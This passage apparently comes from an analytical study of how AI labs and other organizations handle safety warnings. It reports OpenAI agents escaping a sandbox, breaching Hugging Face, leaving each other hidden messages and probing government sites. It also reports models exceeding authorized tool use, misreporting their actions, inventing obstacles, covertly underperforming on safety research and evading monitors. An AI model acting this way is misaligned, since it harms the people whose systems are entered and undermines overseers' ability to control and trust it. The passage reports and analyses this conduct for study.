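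The start of the Davis-Besse affair is this section's best example of action before an accident. The cracks at Oconee had hurt nobody, but within six months the NRC had asked every plant of that general type about its nozzles. The Union of Concerned Scientists, often a harsh critic, called the response "stellar." Ten of the 12 plants most at risk met the inspection deadline. Some of them had already planned a shutdown for that autumn, so the inspection cost them much less than it would have cost FirstEnergy.

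## OpenAI's training pauses and cancelled release in 2026

The US Navy and the nuclear utilities reformed after accidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its work after a small accident and an alarming evaluation within a few weeks of each other, before releasing the model that had worried it. Nearly everything known about the episode comes from OpenAI's own posts and what its executives told reporters. Outsiders have no internal records comparable to NASA's emails and console logs, so they know much more about what OpenAI announced than about who inside the company argued for it.

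### A break-in during testing

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased system when the system escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the breach also reached four services that OpenAI did not name. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, by 杨 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI's researchers took about a week to notice. On 5 August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools, had been cooperating for months beforehand and had left one another messages that employees did not know about.

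OpenAI could have noticed sooner. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company had tools for detecting what a model was trying to do, but had not used them in this evaluation because it underestimated the system. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) counted at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents in three weeks. Testers had deliberately lowered the safeguards, which made good containment more important.

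This lapse looks more like the confidence of the staff at Davis-Besse, who expected nozzle cracks to appear at other plants first. Threat rigidity doesn't explain it, because it happened before anyone was alarmed.

Once OpenAI knew, it quickly stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, and staff then reviewed the halted projects one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes first. Boeing, by contrast, kept building planes with the old software for months after the Lion Air crash. But halting experiments costs a company much less than halting a factory, and OpenAI's customers could keep using its products.

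### The finding about Astra

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of testing and consultation with experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, its upcoming model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and added that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for hacking.

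OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that Astra was dangerous. As under SUBSAFE, the people who wanted to carry on would have had to show that Astra was below the threshold.

OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It began monitoring every use in which the model could act through tools, including training and testing. It also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution."

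OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires much of this at the Critical level, but the company still showed that it would follow its own rule when doing so was expensive.

Some of the slowdown also came before the rule applied. By 18 August, OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks, so it must have begun the pause by about 4 August, before the finding on Astra. At the security conference that week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security." The breach probably prompted this slowdown, although OpenAI later told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically."

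### What OpenAI stopped and what it cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, is the fullest account of the response. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, often using tools to take actions, and an automated grader rewards good results. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring.

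OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI said it would first do smaller runs to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Many other Astra projects were also waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

OpenAI also changed how it monitors its models. Until then it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, which it said was internal use of its most advanced models and its major reinforcement learning runs. That description seems to conflict with an outside test by the evaluation group METR, which found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began. Under the new system, simple detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive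 automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," but it did not give a total. It estimated that monitoring a model adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run it. Experts told Forlini's magazine, Fortune, that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is small for OpenAI. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that the company had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter. The lost time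 probably mattered more than the money, and executives did not estimate how long the delays would last.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to avoid any delay. Its revenue had grown 18 percent in a quarter, which disappointed some investors because Anthropic was growing faster, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI still moved many researchers and a lot of computing power to monitoring and to alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend.

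Sam Altman, the chief executive, also said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. This weakens the claim that OpenAI put safety ahead of its release schedule, because the pause was not expected to delay the next releases.

Altman told reporters that no single event had decided the matter, but that models were improving faster than researchers had expected and several observations had shown varying degrees of misalignment. Mia Glaese, who leads work on safety and alignment, said that OpenAI was still far from returning to normal. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, said OpenAI's researchers were worried because the problem had turned out to be older and more widespread than they first thought, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Shipper was speaking secondhand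 and the executives were speaking for publication, but all three placed the threat in OpenAI's own models and practices. The 1981 theory predicts rigidity mainly when a group blames outsiders, so OpenAI's relative openness in August does not contradict it.

### A Critical model on the market

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. By then it had rated the model Critical for hacking, the first model it had placed at that level. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence.

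OpenAI argued for releasing Astra on the grounds that it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol and had more protection around it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. The company had also used the Hugging Face breach to build a test in which a model faces a very hard or impossible task and may be tempted to go beyond what it is allowed to do. OpenAI reported that, without the safeguards used in its products, Sol attacked something outside its authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also now required models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use them inside the company.

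OpenAI's monitoring relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. The same overview reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write anything incriminating there. Astra could do badly on an evaluation without getting caught when testers told it to. It could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage that testers had asked for.

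Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, publicly called himself "deeply worried" by the trend and said the company's strategy had no good substitute for this kind of monitoring, according to Transformer, an AI policy publication. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested Astra before its release, found that the model recognized it was being tested so often that the results gave little assurance. This also reduces the value of the perfect score on the test OpenAI built from the breach, since a model may stay within bounds because it knows it is being tested.

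On 28 September, however, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model had invented identities to deceive software developers and tried to slip harmful code into shared projects. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, found the behavior worrying because the model also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI had tested for a repeat of its last accident, while the institute tested different situations, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that the improvement was narrower than OpenAI's figures implied.

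### The second halt

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents did things nobody had asked them to do while searching US government websites. Within hours, it halted training of its latest models, according to Condon's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

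In one incident, agents found and used access keys for Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another, they took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Neither agency found that the agents had reached private data or done damage. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried to hack into the Education Department's site and failed. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

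OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," and that it expected to "hit pause" again as problems came up. The incidents that led it to stop training did far less harm than the Hugging Face breach, which Altman still considered the most severe. This suggests that OpenAI had become less tolerant of such incidents, whereas NASA had become more tolerant of foam strikes.

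OpenAI told the public about the summer incidents only after it had gone through a two-week pause, tightened its security and released GPT-6 Astra. In the week of the second halt in training, it also released two more models it had already trained, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI might have announced the model at its annual developer conference the next day.

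*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. The first tested whether the model stayed within the scope its users had authorized, and GPT-6.1 used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its assignment without asking permission. The second tested whether it reported its actions honestly, and it tried to hide what it had or had not done. Each failing makes the other worse, because a user who gets a false report is unlikely to notice that the model overstepped. Jain's account, as relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), includes no scores, so readers can't judge how far short the model fell.

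The case closely resembles that of the hypothetical lab whose model failed an honesty test a month before release, but OpenAI canceled the release instead of responding rigidly with a routine fix and releasing on time. Its published rules set no limit for deception and did not clearly require it to cancel over a model's tendencies, so the decision was a matter of judgment. Canceling was against the company's immediate commercial interest, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models.

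Other explanations are possible. In August, soon after several managers left OpenAI, readers in China suggested that a "safety pause" could be a cover for a training run that had gone badly, or simply marketing. Outsiders can't rule out the first. Marketing is less likely, since investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, as Jackson (2026) pointed out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. The British findings on GPT-6 Astra also make Jain's account more believable, because an independent tester observed similar behavior in a closely related model.

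Jain compared GPT-6.1 with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale and which the institute had just found attacking targets without permission. If OpenAI judges each new model mainly against the previous one, its standard depends on how safe that previous model was. NASA's engineers made a similar mistake when they judged O-ring damage by what earlier flights had survived.

### Worse work on safety research

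On 4 November, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a paper about GPT-6 Astra, which it was selling at the time. The paper reported that the model did worse work on some safety research without telling the people who had assigned the work. Employees had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles.

To test the suspicion, OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research, meaning work to make models more powerful. Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the tasks were described as capabilities research and about 10 percent, more than a third fewer, when they were described as safety research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

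The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks appeared unpleasant, such as teaching a model to evade its monitors, which researchers do to improve the monitors. OpenAI wrote that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. Researchers would then have known to find another way of doing the work, whereas a quiet failure could lead them to conclude that an approach doesn't work when it does.

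OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior. In September, the company had reported that Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to. The November study found something similar in ordinary work. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that OpenAI had paused in August, but the company did not find the exact cause. This matters especially because OpenAI moved staff and computing to safety research after a scare, and its models do a growing share of that research.

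Commercial self-interest does not easily explain why OpenAI published the study. Customers can at least take a Critical rating for hacking as a sign that a model is powerful, but from this result they learn that the model may do poor work and hide it. The result also weakens OpenAI's claim at the release that Astra was better aligned than Sol. Threat rigidity predicts that managers would withhold or discount the finding. However, OpenAI published the study two months after the release and kept selling the model.

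### Seven weeks to GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. It rated both Critical for hacking and High for biological and chemical dangers, and it rated Astra High for the ability to speed up AI research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

After canceling GPT-6.1, OpenAI said it would keep building on the same base model, the version that exists before the later stages of training, while it worked on the failings. So it looked for a remedy in those later stages and in the safeguards around the model. In August it had already announced that, across more of the training process, it was improving graders to catch unsafe behavior, training models to be more honest about what they had done, and discouraging them from exploiting weaknesses in the grading. GPT-6.1 failed on honesty six weeks after that announcement,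 although much of its training may have come earlier.

By November, OpenAI was also testing more specifically for dishonest reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the models, has a separate section on "blocker deception," which apparently means misreporting obstacles to a task. Employees had seen GPT-6 Astra do something similar. The card also has a chapter on how OpenAI used the new models internally. The summer's problems had begun during internal use.

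The clearest changes between July and November are therefore in containment, monitoring and testing. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI corrected what made GPT-6.1 deceptive. A better score on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed would be encouraging but not conclusive, as with the hypothetical lab. Thirteen days before the release, OpenAI had reported that it did not know exactly why GPT-6 Astra underperformed.

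### Who could stop the work, and who heard about it

Control did not clearly become more centralized. OpenAI's rules normally leave these decisions to the chief executive, so Altman's prominence in August is not evidence of centralization. Some authority moved down to the teams that receive serious alerts, who are now expected to stop a training run themselves if they can't explain an alert within half an hour. However, OpenAI's August posts do not identify who ordered the halts or who decides when work can resume. The teams' power to stop a run matters less if a few executives can restart it soon afterward.

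Information seems to have spread more widely inside OpenAI, which monitored more of its models' activity and sent the alerts to three teams. The company shared findings from its own tests with outsiders faster than it told people whose systems its agents had entered. It published its finding about Astra within a day, but on 18 August it still had not released a full technical account of the Hugging Face breach, and the public did not learn of the incidents on government websites until late September. Jackson also reports that when OpenAI's agents accessed medical data held by the Australian government, the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. Legal liability would explain the difference in speed better than stress does.

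Judging by OpenAI's own account, it clearly shifted resources, but it did not publish how many researchers it moved, and the fate of its preparedness team remains in dispute. Spending on monitoring is more convincing evidence of the shift than a promise of staff because the cost recurs. OpenAI extended the monitoring to outside customers' use of Astra with tools, so it now pays for monitoring in its products as well as in its laboratories.

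OpenAI changed how it trains models more than how it releases them. It had run some tests without monitoring, but after August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol. It continued to release models, with one Astra model in September, smaller models later that month, and another Astra model in November.

### A change of course, or a pause in the usual cycle

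On the favorable reading, OpenAI discovered that its safeguards were inadequate for its models and made a serious sacrifice to improve them. It began slowing down before its rules required it, while investors were complaining about its growth, and then gave up a major release just before its own conference. This fits the concept of problem-driven search from the behavioral theory of the firm. OpenAI found a fault, moved resources toward fixing it and tried new methods when the old ones failed. If its managers felt threatened, as their public statements suggest, their conduct in these months is some evidence against threat rigidity.

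Critics can argue that a pause has become one more step in an otherwise unchanged cycle of release and repair, lasting about as long as engineers need to strengthen the monitoring. The Critical finding delayed GPT-6 Astra by a few weeks at most, and possibly not at all, since OpenAI had not announced a release date. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, and GPT-6.2 came out between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned date, depending on which day in October that was. The company also expects further pauses.

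The critics are mostly right about releases, but they give too little weight to GPT-6.1. A company that only wanted to keep its cycle going could have added a filter, described the problem in the system card and released the model in October. OpenAI had done roughly that in September, when it sold GPT-6 Astra and frankly described how hard the model was to monitor. By the end of the month, the company's standards may have changed, or GPT-6.1's results may have been so much worse that no careful manager would have released it. The unpublished scores could help show which explanation is right.

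Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision about GPT-6.1, but that no private company should make such a decision, because its rivals have a strong incentive to take advantage of a delay. OpenAI invited government agencies and outside groups to test Astra, but none of them had to approve the release. The company chose the tests, set the standard for passing them, and decided when it was confident enough to resume.

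Outsiders can study the halts and the canceled release only because OpenAI announced them, which also limits what the episode can show about threat rigidity. If OpenAI's executives had explained away a bad score that spring and released the model on schedule, the company would have had no halt or cancellation to announce.

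## Staff who carried warnings at OpenAI, Meta and xAI

Companies rarely disclose the warnings they ignored, so outsiders usually learn about them from employees, often ones who have just resigned or lost their jobs. In 2025 and 2026, such people made serious accusations against OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Their accounts need some care, because fired employees have a reason to describe their firing as retaliation, and companies that expect a lawsuit have one to explain as little as possible.

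These accounts are relevant to the prediction that companies restrict information when threatened. But companies also have ordinary reasons to restrict it. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help a criminal do the same. Rivals would like to know how a lab trains its models, and an interview with a child is private.

One way to tell whether a company is guarding a secret or avoiding a finding is to check whether researchers could have taken the same finding to the same people by a route the company approved. A company guarding a secret can let researchers pass on what they found with the sensitive details removed, while one avoiding the finding will have no such route or will close it once somebody uses it.

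### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI had halted training for the second time six days earlier and confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra three days earlier.

Two of the three had worked on the problems that worried OpenAI most that summer. Korbak, who had said publicly that he was worried about the monitoring of Astra's reasoning, had looked into why that monitoring had become harder. He was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had worked on the same investigation and on alignment evaluations. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

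OpenAI's stated reason was that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed a more specific allegation from the Journal's sources that the researchers had given confidential information to an outside AI safety organization.

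Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI did not publicly link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face breach. But Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, in a conversation and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added.

### What the three researchers say

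On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They answer the accusations one person at a time, and the three cases are quite different.

Korbak argues in his defense that the rules did not yet exist. The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was writing its internal policies during the work. The letter states that he tried to follow those policies as they stood at the time, and that an outside investigator could hardly trust OpenAI without close contact.

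Balesni had been trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable, which required talking to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had given her for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox without showing whom they were for, and she accidentally opened a sensitive one. She says she told the executive within minutes.

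All three deny giving the technology news site The Information the material for its 1 September article about concerns over monitoring Astra. They write that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention a rumor about a board-level memo that somebody had shared, and say OpenAI never asked them about it.

OpenAI replied the next morning that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The two sides therefore disagree about whether, before Korbak and Balesni shared anything, OpenAI had a written rule on what staff could tell outside evaluators. Documents could settle this, but the company has not published such a rule or said which policies it means. It also has not named the recipient of the information, described the information,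 or explained why three people with such different cases lost their jobs at the same time.

### Security or rigidity at OpenAI

The innocent explanation deserves weight, because a company in no distress might also have acted on each of OpenAI's concerns. OpenAI had just suffered a leak about the design of its most advanced model, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, when lawyers usually become strict about who holds confidential information. Its models could attack well-defended systems, so the details of how they did it were dangerous in the wrong hands. Wang's case looks like a matter of privacy, whether or not dismissal was a fair response.

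Threat rigidity is another possible explanation. In August, OpenAI's leaders saw their own models as the threat, and the company became fairly open. By late September they also faced a leaker, a hostile press and disappointed investors. According to the 1981 theory, outside threats like these tend to turn a group against its dissenters. Leaders might then have started to see staff whose jobs involved talking to outsiders as part of the threat. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three accused OpenAI of using pretexts to punish them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers, which the company denied.

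OpenAI had an approved route for sharing material with METR, since it had hired the evaluator and made Korbak its contact. It is unclear how much OpenAI would share through that route. If METR could have obtained the same material by a formal request, OpenAI was probably enforcing a procedure, but if OpenAI would have refused because the material was embarrassing, the dismissals look more like suppression. METR could help clarify this by describing what it asked for and what it received.

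OpenAI's later conduct somewhat supports the innocent explanation. The three had feared that their dismissal would become an excuse for ending the work with METR, but OpenAI kept working with it. On 22 October METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which described several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitors. In November OpenAI published its study of GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance and *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, on the problem Korbak had been working on. The same month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with METR and three other embedded assessors, outside evaluators whose access is close to an employee's. OpenAI can redact confidential material from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

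But staff also pass on warnings outside formal reports. Korbak's and Balesni's work depended on frequent, informal contact with outsiders, and the letter argues that people who can't tell what contact is allowed will stop making it. That could happen even if all three dismissals were justified. An employee who has seen a security guard walk a colleague out of the building, but doesn't know which rule the colleague broke, may keep quiet, as junior airline crew members sometimes did under stress.

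The letter does not measure how widespread or strong that fear is, and some signs suggest that dissent inside OpenAI had been quite open. The letter mentions that 394 employees had signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. The researchers asked OpenAI to circulate their letter internally and to state how staff may work with outside safety groups. Publishing that rule would take little effort if the company's policies are as clear as it says.

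### David Robinson's case against trial and error

Two days after the Journal's report, David Robinson announced in an essay for The Atlantic that he had left OpenAI. He had spent three and a half years there and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). News reports did not link his resignation to the dismissals. Robinson left a few weeks after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning of his own.

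Robinson wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error." The company calls this iterative deployment, which means putting a model into use, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures," because a company that learns from its failures has to have some. He argued that these failures grow as models become more capable, and gave the Hugging Face breach as an example.

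A former OpenAI safety staffer wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). In a well-designed plant, one person's mistake does not lead to a disaster, because something else catches it. He wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

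The argument is strongest where a single failure could be too large to recover from, since there would be no chance to apply its lessons. It is weaker as a general case against releasing models early, because some faults appear only in ordinary use, especially in a model that recognizes tests as often as Astra did. A company that planned for longer without releasing anything might mostly collect more test results of little value. The nuclear industry is also a less clear-cut example than Robinson's comparison suggests, since it learned much of its discipline from the Three Mile Island accident and still missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

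OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. A spokesperson also said the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of these measures are improvements made after something went wrong, which is the method Robinson was criticizing. Only the last addresses his argument directly, but it would require OpenAI to decide in advance how much capability it can safely manage, and the company has not published a figure or test for that.

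Robinson described his former colleagues at OpenAI as smart people who try to make good choices, but he thought they lacked time because the company "sprints from one launch to the next." In Gilbert's terms, he was accusing OpenAI of routine rigidity, because the pattern of launching and repairing stayed the same. His complaint does not really concern the narrowing of information. His job was to publish findings, and in the passages that news outlets quoted, he did not accuse OpenAI of removing any.

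### What OpenAI's exit terms used to forbid

Two years earlier, the writer of an essay like Robinson's could have lost a lot of money. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI that April because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as AI approached human level. He declined to sign and was prepared to lose his equity, which made up 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, an account of that spring's departures.

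Kokotajlo remained bound by a separate confidentiality agreement after he refused these terms, so protecting trade secrets can't explain them. The additional clause restricted opinions and public facts. OpenAI gave the paperwork to departing staff in general, not in response to a particular finding, so threat rigidity doesn't explain it well either. Many companies use non-disparagement clauses to protect their reputations, but OpenAI's terms were unusual because they threatened pay that people had already earned.

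Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed by the terms, that he had not known about them, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company told former employees that it would not do so, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticize it. In October 2024 it published a policy on how employees can raise concerns. These changes lasted at least to the extent that Robinson could criticize OpenAI in a national magazine as soon as he left. They covered formal complaints and what people may say after leaving, but not what current staff may tell a private evaluator in the course of their work, which was the subject of the 2026 dispute.

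### Meta's research on young users

The best-documented complaints about Meta concern social media and virtual reality, and most predate its chatbots. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave journalists and Congress thousands of pages of internal documents, including research in which teenage girls reported that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies.

The Washington Post reported in September 2025 that Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children, about six weeks after Haugen's disclosures. The report drew on documents that four current and former employees had given to Congress. Researchers were advised that they could reduce the company's risk by involving lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would cover their communications, or by writing up findings more vaguely and avoiding words such as "illegal."

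One of the four, the researcher Jason Sattizahn, described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in Meta's virtual reality. Sattizahn said a manager ordered that the recording and the written notes about the teenager's remarks be deleted. He and another former researcher, Cayce Savage, testified about Meta's practices to a Senate subcommittee that month.

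Meta said the accusations were based on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative." It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. It also said that privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

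Privacy could well explain deleting the recording. It explains deleting the notes less easily, since a researcher could have written down that a child had reported an adult's advances, leaving out names and other private details. If the product's designers learned of the finding another way, the deletion did little to restrict what Meta knew. If they didn't, the company lost a warning that it could have kept lawfully.

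Meta's change to its research rules comes closer to threat rigidity than anything known about OpenAI, because Meta made its own researchers' findings harder to read within weeks of a public shock. Legal liability is still a strong rival explanation, since preparation for lawsuits would also account for everything the Post described. Reports from before and after the change could help distinguish the two. Meta was managing its legal risk if executives kept getting the same numbers in more careful language, but it had begun to hide problems from its own executives if the numbers stopped reaching them. The figure of 180 studies can't settle this, because it counts approvals and doesn't show what researchers could write or who read it.

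Meta has also been accused of having dropped unwelcome research before Haugen's leak. In November 2025 Reuters reported on court filings about Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and loneliness. The plaintiffs, US school districts, alleged that Meta suppressed the result. Meta said it had stopped the project because its method was flawed. If the school districts are right, Haugen's disclosures may only have led Meta to formalize an existing practice.

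### Warnings about Meta's chatbots

In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta employees in several departments had warned that the company's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play, even with users who said they were under 18. Meta called the Journal's own tests of the chatbots manufactured, but it restricted such role-play for accounts registered to minors.

That August, Reuters published parts of an internal document of more than 200 pages on what Meta's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a bot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta confirmed the document was genuine but said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

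According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved these rules, so nobody had hidden them from management. A large group apparently had the text and still approved it, whereas in a case of narrowed information the people who approve a decision don't know what is wrong with it. They seem more likely to have approved the rules out of habit, or after each reading only their own part, than because of stress. Minutes or comments on the drafts could show whether anyone objected and what happened to the objection.

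In January 2026 New Mexico's attorney general released internal Meta messages as part of a lawsuit. Reuters reported that Meta's child-safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots in the messages, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had approved giving minors access to the company's AI companions. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively and said the records showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. The same month, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

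If the messages are representative, staff raised their warnings through approved channels with people who could act on them, and those people disagreed. In the virtual-reality case, by contrast, researchers say Meta prevented them from keeping a record. Combining the two cases would make Meta look more secretive about AI warnings than the chatbot evidence shows, and perhaps make its executives look less responsible for the outcome.

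Employees at Meta had less public guidance than those at OpenAI on how to take a concern further. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, assessed seven developers, including Meta and xAI, and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. A company may have good rules that it keeps private, but then outsiders can't check whether an employee who went to the press had another choice.

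### Objections at xAI before and after the Grok images

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, would edit photographs of real people to show them in transparent clothing or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

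Staff had raised objections before the scandal. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that safety employees at X had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce sexualized images of children and celebrities. It also reported that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Unnamed sources told CNN that employees had raised concerns about Grok's output with Musk himself. One source said that at a meeting in the weeks before the scandal, Musk was unhappy about the restrictions on Grok's image generator.

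Around the time of that meeting, three people with safety responsibilities left xAI: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on the later stages of training; and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behavior. None publicly gave the dispute over restrictions as the reason. AI researchers change jobs often, and xAI lost many people in other roles that winter, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the dispute caused them to leave. A former employee told The Verge that "safety is a dead org at xAI."

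On 9 January the company limited image requests to Grok on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images without changing what the model would make. Five days later, as regulators in several countries investigated or threatened to, X said it would block all users, including subscribers, from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters then tested Grok again and found that it still often produced sexualized pictures of people, even when the reporters said the person had not consented.

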